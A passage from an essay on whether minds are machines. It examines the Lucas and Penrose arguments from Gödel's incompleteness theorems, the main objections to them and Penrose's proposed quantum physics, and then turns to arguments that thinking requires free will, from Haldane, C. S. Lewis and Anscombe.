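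This is sound logic, but finding Gödel sentences is a routine procedure, so it seems a machine could do what Lucas does. The statistician I. J. Good objected that if Lucas could *prove* he would always win, someone could use the proof to design a machine that always won too. Lucas accepts that each refutation is mechanical, but he thinks no one can program the general ability to see how to go on, which a mind acquires when it gets "the hang of" the argument.

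The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a mind could go on producing Gödel sentences indefinitely. After an endless series of them there is always a next one, and then another endless series. Keeping track of them requires the transfinite ordinals, which continue the counting after all the whole numbers. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene had shown that no program can name all the ordinals this requires, and Hofstadter suggested that people might run out of names as well. Lucas replied that finding the names is the mechanist's problem, because the mind only has to take one more step from wherever the mechanist has stopped. This is a fair description of the contest, but each step also requires Lucas to know that the mechanist's latest machine is consistent, which gets harder as the machines get more complicated.

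### The missing premise

Hilary Putnam made this objection in "Minds and Machines" (1960), before Lucas's paper appeared in print. Gödel's reasoning lets me prove "if the system is consistent, then G". The machine can prove that too, as we saw in deriving the second theorem. I do better than the machine only if I can establish that its system is consistent and so assert G without the condition. Rucker (2020) still considers this the best counterargument.

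Putnam's point is that Lucas confuses two claims:

- I can see that if the system is consistent, G is true.
- If the system is consistent, I can see that G is true.

The first does not imply the second. Suppose I have bet on heads and someone has tossed a coin inside a closed box. I can see that if the coin landed heads, I have won. It does not follow that if the coin landed heads, I can see that I have won.

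It is easy to be wrong about whether a system is consistent. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system from which he meant to derive all of arithmetic, and published the first volume in 1893. In June 1902, when the second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his axioms led to a contradiction. They implied that there is a class of all classes that are not members of themselves, and such a class would be a member of itself if and only if it were not.

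Someone who applied Lucas's method to Frege's system in 1901 would have constructed its Gödel sentence and, trusting the system as Frege did, concluded that they could see the sentence was true. But Frege's system is inconsistent, so it proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. That sentence is true only if the system does not prove it, so it is false. Their mistake would have felt the same as seeing the truth of a consistent system's Gödel sentence.

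Lucas answered Putnam in *Satan Stultified* (1968, reprinted 2003). He says the mechanist can supply the missing premise, that the machine is consistent. Anyone who claims that a certain machine is equivalent to Lucas must admit this, because an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all, and Lucas does not. Lucas can also ask the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent, and so is not equivalent to Lucas. If it can't, it is consistent, and Lucas can assert the sentence when the machine cannot. He later added that a mechanist who doesn't know the answer hasn't prepared his case properly.

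A mechanist may have good reasons to think that the mind is a certain machine without knowing whether that machine is consistent. A neuroscientist could in principle copy the workings of a brain and have no idea whether the resulting program would ever contradict itself. Lucas says that he can then consider each possibility in turn, and that while he assumes the machine is consistent, he can conclude that G is true. This is correct, but it again shows only that G is true if the machine is consistent. I can assume that a coin landed heads, and conclude under that assumption that I have won, without knowing how it landed. The machine can reason from an assumption in the same way.

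Lucas has a better case for ordinary arithmetic. He points out that people can know something without being infallible about it, and we have excellent reasons to believe that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved their consistency using a principle that goes beyond them. So people can recognise the truth of some Gödel sentences. But a machine limited to those axioms would be a poor candidate for a human mind. Lucas's argument requires us to recognise the consistency of a machine that matches everything a mathematician could ever establish, and our confidence in the axioms of arithmetic doesn't extend to such a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later tried to repair this part of the argument.

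### Machines that make mistakes

Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake that people confuse when they say that machines can't make mistakes. An error of functioning is a fault in the equipment, while an error of conclusion is a false statement. A machine in perfect working order can still make errors of conclusion, for example if it is programmed to type "0 = 1". Lucas's first premise may therefore be true of a machine without showing that the machine is consistent, because it can follow its instructions exactly and still produce statements that contradict each other.

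This was central to Turing's reply to what he called the mathematical objection. In 1948, in a passage Copeland quotes, he argued that a machine must sometimes fail to answer only if we are "not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result". Around 1951 he said that mathematicians cannot have the power to hit on entirely new methods without also risking mistakes. A fair comparison that allows people to be wrong sometimes must allow machines to be wrong sometimes too.

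A judge of halting that can revise its answer shows how much this changes. The new judge answers "never stops" immediately, then runs p on x and switches its answer to "stops" if p stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is right for every program. This includes `contrary`, which stops on receiving the first answer, so the judge switches to the second. But when the judge answers "never stops", nobody has a general way to tell whether that answer is final.

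Lucas considered a machine of this general type, suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers, which would add unproved statements to its axioms and drop them if they led to a contradiction. He replied that the machine would still be following rules, so one could still construct a Gödel sentence for it. I think this is a mistake. Gödel's theorem applies to systems whose proofs a machine can check, and in general no machine can check that a provisional statement will survive. The statements the machine never drops therefore need not be the theorems of any formal system. Self-correcting machines have their own limits, on harder questions such as whether a program stops on every possible input, but nobody has shown that people are free of those limits.

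Copeland finds a further reply in Turing's remarks on learning. A mathematician who learns a new method of proof may be equivalent to one Turing machine before and to another afterwards. Lucas might show that she doesn't remain equivalent to the first machine for the rest of her life, but that wouldn't show that she is ever anything other than a machine. This reply is weak if a fixed rule governs all the changes, because a single machine can then go through the entire sequence, as Gödel pointed out to the logician Hao Wang. Turing wanted learning machines to include a random element, and real learners also receive information from outside, so there may be no such rule.

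Lucas answers that people are fallible without being inconsistent machines. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If p is true, then "p or the moon is made of cheese" is true, and if p is also false, the moon must be made of cheese. A machine with a contradiction in its system could therefore prove everything, but people are selective about what they assert, and when they find a contradiction they correct it rather than believe everything. Lucas also rejects a machine that avoids this problem by following a rule such as "if you have proved both p and not-p, throw away the longer proof", because he thinks it would be irrational to accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another only because the conclusion is unwelcome.

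These are reasonable remarks about people, but they don't exclude inconsistent machines. A contradiction leads to every other statement only if someone draws the necessary inferences, and neither people nor programs draw every inference open to them. Nobody used Frege's axioms to prove that 1 = 2 in the nine years between their publication and Russell's letter pointing out the contradiction. A machine's contradiction might likewise stay hidden for longer than a human lifetime. In the 1990 talk, Lucas conceded that against this suggestion the Gödelian argument "can avail us nothing". He objected instead that a mechanist who accepts it has abandoned reason, and so can't make a rational case for mechanism. That objection seems much too strong, because a reasoner with a hidden inconsistency can still be right about nearly everything, and Frege's work on logic was valuable despite the contradiction.

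### A sentence for Lucas, and Lewis's two replies

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley distrusted the whole procedure. In *Minds, Machines and Godel: A Reply to Mr Lucas* (1962) he called it "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He is best known for a sentence that performs the same trick on Lucas:

Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he is claiming that he can't consistently do what he is doing. Other people can assert it without difficulty, and it seems to be true. So the rest of us can state a truth that Lucas can't, but nobody would conclude that we have a different kind of mind from his. Similarly, a machine's inability to assert its own Gödel sentence doesn't by itself show that those who can assert it aren't machines.

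A supporter of Lucas can answer that Whiteley's sentence resembles the old paradox "this statement is untrue", which is suspect because it refers directly to itself. A Gödel sentence, by contrast, is an ordinary statement about numbers, and its construction shows how it comes to refer to itself. Because of this difference, Whiteley's sentence doesn't prove that people have Gödelian limits. But Lucas needs to prove that people have no such limits, and the only reason his argument gives is his confidence that he can always see which systems are consistent.

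The American philosopher David Lewis tried to state exactly what that ability would have to be. In *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969, reprinted 2003), he says Lucas's critics have missed the true and important point that anyone who accepts a set of statements as true should accept that it is consistent. Lewis turns this into a rule of inference that lets Lucas go from a set of established statements, generated by some machine, to the statement that they are consistent. Adding the rule to ordinary arithmetic gives what he calls Lucas arithmetic. No machine can produce exactly the theorems of Lucas arithmetic, so if Lucas could establish all of them, he would not be a machine.

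But some proofs in Lucas arithmetic are infinitely long, because the rule can take infinitely many premises. No machine can check even all the finite ones. Lewis explains that checking whether someone has used the rule correctly requires determining whether a given set of statements is the entire output of a given machine, and a general method for that would also solve the halting problem. Someone who could recognise every correct proof could therefore do something no machine can, so assuming that Lucas can do this assumes what he is trying to prove.

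Lucas complained that critics turned his game into an ordinary proof, so Lewis (1979), in *Lucas Against Mechanism II*, keeps to the game. He separates the arithmetic that Lucas would ordinarily produce from what he would produce if accused of being some machine M. The accusation may well lead Lucas to assert M's Gödel sentence, because it gives him the premise that M is consistent. We should then compare him with M as it would respond to the same accusation, rather than with M's ordinary output. A machine that can take in new information might use the same premise to reach the same sentence. Lucas replied that if he is M, then M understands arithmetic as well as he does, so on that supposition he can see that its Gödel sentence is true. However, M can presumably also see this on the same supposition.

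### A machine that cannot know which machine it is

Benacerraf asked what survives of the argument if we make it rigorous. Suppose that I can prove only truths, and that there is some machine M for which all of these hold:

- I can prove that M's system includes basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that M produces nothing except what follows from things I can prove.
- M produces everything that follows from things I can prove.

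Everything I can prove is true, so it is all consistent, and this reasoning proves it. I can also prove that M produces only what follows from things I can prove, so I can prove that M is consistent. Because I know that M's system includes basic arithmetic, I can prove this in its arithmetical form, Con(M). But M produces everything I can prove, so M proves Con(M). By the second incompleteness theorem, M is then inconsistent. Since everything M produces follows from things I can prove, I am inconsistent too, which contradicts the supposition that I prove only truths.

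At least one of the three claims about M must therefore be false. Lucas rejects the last and concludes that his mind goes beyond every machine. But the contradiction also disappears if M does match me and I cannot prove one of the other two. I could be a Turing machine with a program so complicated that I cannot find out what it is. Even a readable copy of my program wouldn't help, because I still couldn't prove both that it includes arithmetic and that it never goes beyond what I can prove. Benacerraf concludes that if I am a Turing machine, my nature prevents me from obeying the instruction to "know thyself". Krajewski (2020) also rejects Lucas's conclusion but accepts a limit on self-knowledge, that we cannot prove our own consistency.

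Lucas thought this position was empty. A mechanist who says that Lucas is a machine, but can only answer "yourself" when Lucas asks which one, has told him nothing. Lucas also accused Benacerraf's mechanist of a kind of ω-inconsistency, because the mechanist says that Lucas is some machine even though, for each machine, there is an argument that Lucas is not that machine.

The complaint about emptiness is unconvincing. A doctor who says that some gene is causing a disease, without knowing which, has made a definite claim and may have good evidence for it. As for the other charge, Lucas's argument against each machine works only if he can tell that the machine is consistent, and the dispute is about whether he always can.

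Benacerraf's reconstruction assumes that whatever I can prove is true, and he warned in an appendix that this can lead to a contradiction. If I could prove the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence", it would be true, and then I couldn't prove it. So I can't prove it. But that is a proof of the sentence, so I can prove it after all. The contradiction doesn't depend on machines or the incompleteness theorems. It comes from combining the informal notion of proof with principles that seem obvious. Lucas said that he had avoided the word "prove" in this sense and had spoken of what he could "produce as true". But the same contradiction may arise for that phrase if whatever he can produce as true must be true.

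### What a successful argument would show

Together, these objections show that Lucas has not established his third premise for the relevant machines, though none of them proves that people are machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that the argument, if successful, would refute computationalism and also strong artificial intelligence, defined there as the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as humans.

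A machine could lack one human ability and still think. The philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked that people don't spend their time uttering theorems, and Lucas agreed that few of us can assert a Gödel sentence and fewer want to. He answered, though, that a machine meant to represent a graduate should at least be able to pass a school mathematics exam. That is a good test of whether the machine has everything a particular human mind has, but not of whether it thinks, since people who have never heard of Gödel or who failed mathematics at school can still think.

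Lucas's claims were narrower than "computers cannot think". He asked whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and he allowed that we may one day build machines that reproduce any particular piece of mindlike behaviour, though not all of it at once. He also accepted that a sufficiently complex construction of valves and relays might come to have a mind of its own, but said it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", because anything that can answer the Gödelian question is not a Turing machine. This would be a real distinction if the device could do something no program can. But an ordinary digital computer is still a Turing machine however complex its program is, and the argument implies only that it could not recognise one truth that some people can. So its computation could still be thinking, even if Lucas were right that some human thinking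 is not computation.

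## Penrose's second argument and Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems than Lucas did. In December 1951, in the Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he argued that at least one of these claims is true:

- The human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine".
- There are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve.

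This is now called Gödel's disjunction. He allowed that both claims might be true. The unsolvable problems he had in mind concern whole-number solutions to equations, so they would not have to be exotic.

Koellner (2018) sets out the reasoning in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Let K be the set of statements the human mind can in principle prove, and suppose some machine produces exactly K. Everything in K is true, because nobody can prove a falsehood. The machine's formal system is therefore consistent, so by the second incompleteness theorem it can't prove the arithmetical statement expressing its own consistency. The mind can prove only what the machine produces, so it can't prove that statement either. It also can't disprove the statement, because the statement is true. So if a machine matches the mind, there is a problem the mind can't solve.

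Lucas asserted the first claim. To get it from the disjunction, he would have to show that the mind can solve every such problem. He argued instead that we can recognise whether any given machine is consistent. Koellner shows how much this assumes by adding the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, to the usual axioms of arithmetic. The resulting system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so anyone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could settle the hypothesis. They could also tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. No program can do that, so assuming that people can always recognise consistency means assuming that they are not machines.

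Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is beyond it, but he didn't think he could prove either belief. He still thought both halves of the disjunction counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it can't be reducible to the brain, which he took to be a finite machine made of neurons. If there are unsolvable problems, mathematics can't be our own creation, since, in his view, a creator necessarily knows all the properties of what he creates. The first inference is unsafe because it assumes that a brain can do only what a Turing machine can, which is a question about physics that Gödel's theorems don't answer. Chess is a counterexample to the premise of the second, since people invented the game and nobody knows whether White can force a win.

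### Whose mind?

The disjunction is of little interest if "the human mind" means the minds of actual people. If humanity doesn't last forever, people will only ever prove a finite list of theorems, and a simple program can print any finite list. Some machine therefore matches us in this sense, and there are certainly problems we will never have time to solve.

Gödel's claim has to be about an idealised mind that has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. Koellner grants it knowledge of every truth of pure logic, although most of these contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. It isn't clear what else such a mind would know. With endless time, mathematicians might keep finding new axioms that deserved belief, or they might run out, and we can't tell which from anything we know about real mathematicians. Koellner doubts that the question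 makes sense in these terms, but accepts them to test the arguments.

The conclusion also applies only to an idealised mind. Even if no machine could match that mind, every actual mathematician might still be a machine that falls short of it. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) asks how mathematicians could recognise and correct their errors by a non-computable standard if they were only computers. But a program can approach a standard that no program can meet, as does the one that judges whether other programs halt and revises its answers.

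### Knowing that you are a machine

The disjunction allows that our minds match some machine. Koellner uses a formal system called EA_T to find out whether any further argument could exclude this. EA_T adds to ordinary arithmetic a notion of truth and an operator K, which means "the ideal mind can prove that". The principles for K assume a very capable mind. It can prove every logical truth and anything that follows from what it can prove. It proves only truths, and whenever it can prove something, it can prove that it can.

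The logician William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EA_T. He also distinguished three claims about machines that are easy to run together:

| Claim | Status in EA_T |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements that the ideal mind can prove | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mind can prove that some Turing machine does this | Consistent (Timothy Carlson, 2000) |
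| There is a particular Turing machine that the ideal mind can prove does this | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

The difference between the last two claims is like the difference between knowing that one lottery ticket will win and knowing which one. Under EA_T, the ideal mind could know that it is a machine, but not which machine it is. Benacerraf had suggested something similar informally, and these results make it precise.

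They show that the principles of EA_T can't refute the idea that a person is a machine, but not that the idea is true. Those principles seem to include everything Lucas relied on, so a supporter of Lucas needs some further principle about minds, or a different framework.

One could also argue that a hidden machine is possible but unbelievable, as Penrose does in part of his case. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this but does not think it threatens artificial intelligence, because we might use an algorithm whose soundness we can't recognise. Penrose finds it hard to see how we could have acquired such an algorithm, since it would have to correctly answer questions that go beyond the standard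 axioms of set theory, and these questions did not affect our remote ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand.

But a general ability that helped our ancestors could also be computational, with mathematics as a by-product. Penrose also treats mathematics as a by-product, so the evolutionary argument doesn't favour a non-computational ability.

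Penrose also argued that we would be able to see that the algorithm was sound, because it would consist of axioms and rules of inference, and we would hardly rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers replied that the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but a single "rule" might then be as complicated as the brain, and we couldn't tell by looking at it whether it was valid.

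### The argument of *Shadows of the Mind*

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument that doesn't require us to inspect the algorithm at all. Most of the book's reviewers missed it, because Penrose presented it through a long story about robot mathematicians. In the shorter version that he gave in 1996, "I am F" means that the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that people can in principle use:

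1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I trust my methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On this supposition the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now established that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If I am F, then F can establish this as well.
6. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ can prove G(F′).
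7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F.

The reasoning doesn't depend on which system F is, so Penrose concludes that no formal system captures human mathematical reasoning.

This argument avoids the usual reply to Lucas, that we can't tell whether a complicated system is consistent. Nobody has to examine F, because its soundness follows from the supposition that I am F and my trust in my own reasoning. Chalmers found the argument free of the obvious flaws in earlier versions. He summarizes it with the premise that I *know* I am F, and so concludes only that I couldn't know this. Penrose answers that he needs only the supposition that I am F, which would make his conclusion stronger.

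### Can you know that you are sound?

Chalmers argues that the problem lies in trusting your own consistency, because being certain of it leads to a contradiction even if you are not a machine. His proof, which the computer scientist Daryl McCullough suggested to him, adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb.

Imagine a reasoner who can do arithmetic and think about its own beliefs. If it can establish something, it can also establish that it believes it. It knows that it draws simple logical consequences from its beliefs, and that whenever it believes something, it believes that it does. Finally, it is certain that it never believes a contradiction. Gödel's technique provides a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G", and the reasoner can argue as follows:

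1. Suppose I believed G. Then I would believe that I believe it.
2. I would also believe what G says, which is that I don't believe it.
3. So I would believe a contradiction. I never do that, so I don't believe G.
4. That is exactly what G says, so G is true.

The reasoner has now established G, so it can establish that it believes G. But it established in step 3 that it doesn't.

This proof doesn't require the reasoner to be a computer, so even an immaterial soul with these properties would contradict itself. When Penrose's argument reaches a contradiction, we can therefore keep the supposition that I am F and give up the assumption that I know I am sound, which Chalmers considers the real source of the problem. He adds that we may still be sound, even though we can't be certain of it.

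Penrose's argument requires me to be certain that I will never accept a proof containing a mistake. He says that the whole point of proof is to instil belief, and doubting one's own methods of proof can seem absurd. But I can trust every proof I have checked without that certainty, and mathematics requires only that trust.

### Penrose's answer

Penrose replies that the contradiction arises only if a reasoner may have beliefs about anything. He restricts the argument to statements that some particular computation never stops. "F is consistent" can be put in this form, because it means that a search for a contradiction in F would never end. To show that self-trust can then be harmless, he describes a reasoner that asserts a statement of this kind if and only if the statement is true. The reasoner may also reflect privately that it asserts only truths. Chalmers's sentence G doesn't lead it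 into contradiction, because G isn't about a computation and so the reasoner never has to assert it.

The example shows that a reasoner can trust itself within limits. However, it keeps the reasoner's thoughts about itself separate from what it asserts, which Penrose's main argument can't do. In step 5, F has to establish "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". That statement is partly about what I can prove, so it isn't a statement about whether a computation stops. If "I am F" means only that F and I agree about which computations never stop, we have no reason to think that F can establish the statement.

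In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern formalizes the argument and reaches a similar result. He finds that it relies on two principles: whatever the ideal mind can prove is true, and the ideal mind can prove whatever we establish in the course of the argument. If these principles apply without restriction to statements about provability, they contradict each other, as the logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s. The argument then establishes nothing, because contradictory premises prove "I am F" as well as "I am not F". If we restrict the principles to arithmetic, step 3 fails along with step 5. The soundness of F′ depends on whether F is right about statements of the form "if I am F, then ...", and these aren't arithmetical.

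The American philosopher Stewart Shapiro had pointed out the inconsistency in 2003, as Chalmers had before him. Shapiro also considered whether the argument could be saved by a less severe restriction, which uses a series of notions of provability, each applying only to statements about the ones before it. He concluded, and Stern agrees, that the same problem would return at every level.

### Has anyone cleared up the paradoxes?

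Gödel had expected difficulties of this kind. According to the logician Hao Wang, who recorded his conversations with Gödel, Gödel thought that a clear proof that the mind is not a machine would be possible once someone resolved the paradoxes about notions like provability. EA_T can't test this hope because it avoids the paradoxes by not allowing statements that refer to their own provability, while Penrose's argument needs provability and truth to apply to statements about provability and truth.

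Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, therefore uses a different system, DTK, which allows this. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain how it avoids paradox. DTK separates determinate statements, which are either true or false, from indeterminate ones such as "this statement is untrue". All arithmetical statements are determinate. If DTK proves both a statement and that the statement is determinate, it follows that the ideal mind can know it. A proof of the statement alone is not enough. The unrestricted claim that F matches everything the mind can know is indeterminate, so Penrose can't use it as he needs to.

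Koellner proves that Gödel's disjunction holds in DTK, that Penrose's argument is invalid there, and that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. Strengthening the principles about provability doesn't change this. He also gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help, but doesn't prove this. So one natural way of resolving the paradoxes does not give Gödel the proof he hoped for.

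Corradini and Galvan think that part of the argument can still be saved. They report that in DTK, if a formal system matches the ideal mind on every arithmetical statement, there is some other determinate statement that the mind can know and the system can't prove. They conclude that mind and machine must differ somewhere. But the extra statement isn't purely mathematical, so the result doesn't identify an arithmetic problem that people can solve and machines can't. It also leaves open that the machine is better at arithmetic than we are, although we then couldn't know that it was consistent. Finally, the result applies only to a mind that satisfies the principles of DTK, and a mechanist can deny that human minds do, for much the same reason that Chalmers denies that we can be certain of our own soundness.

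### The physics that Penrose needs

Even if one of these arguments worked, Penrose would need a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate, because he believes that thinking depends on the brain. The brain would also have to use that process to recognise mathematical truths. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide such a process. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than any known method on a digital computer, but it can't solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve. Randomness isn't enough either, because you can't find out whether a theorem is true by tossing a coin.

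Penrose looks for the process in a part of quantum theory that physicists still argue about. A particle can be in a combination of several states, but a measurement finds it in only one. In the standard theory, chance determines which one. Penrose proposes that gravity makes such a combination collapse into one state without a measurement once the states differ enough, and that the outcome follows a non-computable rule. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

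Each part of this is speculative. Nobody has stated the non-computable rule or explained how it would guide anyone to a mathematical truth. Quantum combinations are also fragile in warm, wet surroundings. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that in the brain they would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take thousandths of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues objected that he had modelled the wrong arrangement, but their own estimate was still only 10 to 100 microseconds. In 2020 an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy found none of the radiation that the simplest model of gravitational collapse predicts. That counts against that model, but Penrose's version may not predict the radiation.

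The proposal also does little to explain consciousness, Penrose's larger concern. He finds it hard to see why carrying out a computation should produce any experience. Chalmers answers that it is just as hard to see why a quantum process in microtubules should produce one.

A further problem is that Gödelian reasoning, as Penrose acknowledges, also works against a Turing machine with an oracle, an imaginary component that correctly answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will stop. If the argument of *Shadows of the Mind* showed that I am not any Turing machine, a similar argument would show that I am not any given oracle machine. Replacing computable physics with non-computable physics would therefore not be enough, because the new physics would also have to escape the argument, and it is hard to see how any precisely stated law could.

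### Undecidability and simulated universes

A more recent argument for non-computable physics doesn't start from the mind. In "Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything" (2025), Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and colleagues consider a theory of everything that consists of axioms and computable rules. Gödel's theorem and related results imply that some truths couldn't be derived from such a theory. They conclude that a complete description of reality needs a non-algorithmic kind of understanding, and that the universe can't be a computer simulation, because a simulation has to follow an algorithm.

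The conclusion about simulation doesn't follow, because a computer can simulate a system without being able to answer every question about it. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, for example, takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Any home computer can run the game, but no program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether all the cells will eventually die. If the Game of Life were a universe, there would be truths about its future that no formal theory could derive, but a computer could still simulate it step by step.

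Physics contains undecidable questions too. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every idealised quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But their proof applies to materials of unlimited size, and the answer for any finite piece is computable. To show that nobody could simulate the universe, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues would have to show that what happens next in some finite region is non-computable. Even that would matter to thinking only if brains depended on such a process.

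### Digital computers and other machines

If Penrose were right about the physics, no digital computer could do everything that a human mathematician can. But brains would still be physical objects that use a natural process, and engineers might learn to build devices that use it too. Such a device would be a machine in the ordinary sense, though not a Turing machine, and Penrose's argument doesn't rule out that it could think.

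Even then, a digital computer might be able to think. Campero and colleagues list non-computable abilities and quantum properties as separate objections to conscious machines, and the same distinction is useful when asking whether machines can think. The claim that thought requires a quantum process in the brain is about material, and it could be true even if a computer could reproduce everything that people say and do. Penrose's Gödelian argument is about what mathematicians can establish. Like Lucas's, it would leave open whether a machine that couldn't establish the same things could think.

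## Does thinking require free will?

Samuel's belief that a machine has no will also supports a short argument that computers cannot think:

1. Thinking requires free will.
2. No digital computer has free will.
3. So no digital computer can think.

The first premise is about thinking in general, so we can test it on people. If it is false, the argument fails even if no computer ever has free will.

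### What kind of free will?

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes all later states. Nobody knows whether it is true. Compatibilists think that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Libertarians (the term is unrelated to politics here) think that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. Some philosophers agree that free will requires determinism to be false but deny that anyone has free will.

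In *Determinism and Mind*, a lecture from the early 1970s, the British philosopher Kenny uses an older distinction between two kinds of liberty. You have liberty of spontaneity when you do something because you want to, and liberty of indifference when you have the power to do something else instead. A man who stays in a room because he wants to, not knowing that someone has locked the door, has liberty of spontaneity but not liberty of indifference. Only liberty of indifference seems to conflict with determinism, and Kenny doubts that even this conflict is real.

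Samuel Johnson thought that we simply know our will is free. Kenny replies that we know from experience only that we often do what we want. Whether our actions have causes that make them inevitable depends on the laws of nature, and we can't discover by looking inward that no law makes them inevitable.

If thinking requires only liberty of spontaneity, determinism is no obstacle to it. The premise that thinking requires free will counts against machines for being deterministic only if the freedom required is incompatible with determinism, and it isn't obvious why thinking would require that kind of freedom.

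### The argument from reasoning

The best reason for believing this comes from the nature of reasoning:

1. If determinism is true, physical causes fix everything that people believe.
2. If physical causes fix a belief, nobody holds it because of the evidence.
3. To reason is to come to believe something because of the evidence.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody reasons.

On this view, a thinker must have a power of judgement that physical causes don't control, which is close to what libertarians mean by free will.

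Epicurus gave an early version of this argument around 300 BC, and the philosopher Karl Popper quotes it in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*. Epicurus said that someone who believes everything happens of necessity cannot criticise those who disagree, because he must admit that their disagreement also happens of necessity. The argument is weak as it stands. If you tell a friend that she has added up a bill wrongly, your remark can make her check it, even if she could not have reached a different total before you spoke.

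The British biologist Haldane (1927), in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*, argued against materialism. If the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he wrote, he would have no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true: "They may be sound chemically, but that does not make them sound logically." He would therefore also have no reason to believe that his brain was made of atoms.

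The Christian writer C. S. Lewis quoted this passage in *Miracles* (1947) and extended the argument to naturalism, the view that nothing exists except nature. According to Smilde's *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (2011), Lewis's rule was that no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. Naturalism would then be a proof that there are no proofs. *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) compares the naturalist's position to saying, "I heard that everything we hear is produced by tinnitus."

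John Lucas, who published his argument from Gödel's theorem in 1961, made the same charge against determinists in *The freedom of the will* (Lucas, 1970). He begins with Marxists who dismiss other people's opinions as expressions of class interest, and Freudians who trace them to childhood. Critics can explain away the Marxists' and Freudians' own opinions in the same way. Likewise, Lucas argues, if determinism is true, the determinist asserts it "merely as the result of his heredity and environment, and nothing else".

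But the Marxist and the Freudian cite causes that would produce the opinion whether or not it was true. A landlord who profits from high rents has a motive to believe that they are good for everyone. A determinist's heredity and environment, however, may include a good education, the experiments he has read about and a brain that can assess them. The word "merely" suggests that none of this played any part, as "just" does in "it just predicts the next word". Physical causes explain both hearing a bell and hearing tinnitus, but a bell is one of those causes only when you hear a bell.

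In a 1992 lecture, *C S Lewis Restoration of Man*, Lucas compared his charge to Gödel's theorem, which he thought had made self-referential arguments of this kind rigorous. But the theorem doesn't make his charge rigorous, because it concerns what a formal system can prove, not what causes people's beliefs. Lucas also conceded that his argument would show only that nobody could rationally hold a doctrine such as determinism, not that the doctrine is false. Even this conclusion depends on the premise that beliefs with physical causes do not rest on evidence. Without that premise, a determinist can say that physical causes led him to his view, some of them by giving him good evidence.

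The argument also has less to do with determinism than it seems. If atoms in the brain sometimes swerved at random, as Epicurus thought atoms did, determinism would be false, but a belief that resulted from a swerve would be no better supported by evidence. Haldane and C. S. Lewis worried that physical causes of any kind seem to leave reasons no role in forming beliefs.

### Causes and grounds

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe answered C. S. Lewis at the Oxford Socratic Club on 2 February 1948, pointing out that he had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. A fever that makes someone see snakes on the bed is an irrational cause because it produces unreasonable beliefs. The ordinary working of nerves is non-rational because nerves don't reason, but that is no reason to distrust the beliefs it produces. *An Analysis of Anscombe’s Criticisms* (2013), though generally sympathetic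 to Lewis, accepts her point that we know certain causes are unreliable only because we have seen them mislead people. We can't extend that finding to every physical cause.

She also distinguished the cause of a belief from the grounds for it. The word "because" introduces a cause in "the road is wet because it rained", but a ground in "it must have rained, because the road is wet", since the wet road didn't cause the rain. An account of someone's brain might fully explain how a belief arose without showing whether it follows from the evidence, so the two explanations don't have to compete.

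This removes the contradiction that C. S. Lewis claimed to find, but a description of reasoning also needs some connection between a person's grounds and his belief. A student may know a valid proof of a theorem and yet believe the theorem only because he dreamed that it was true. He has good grounds, but they are not why he believes it.

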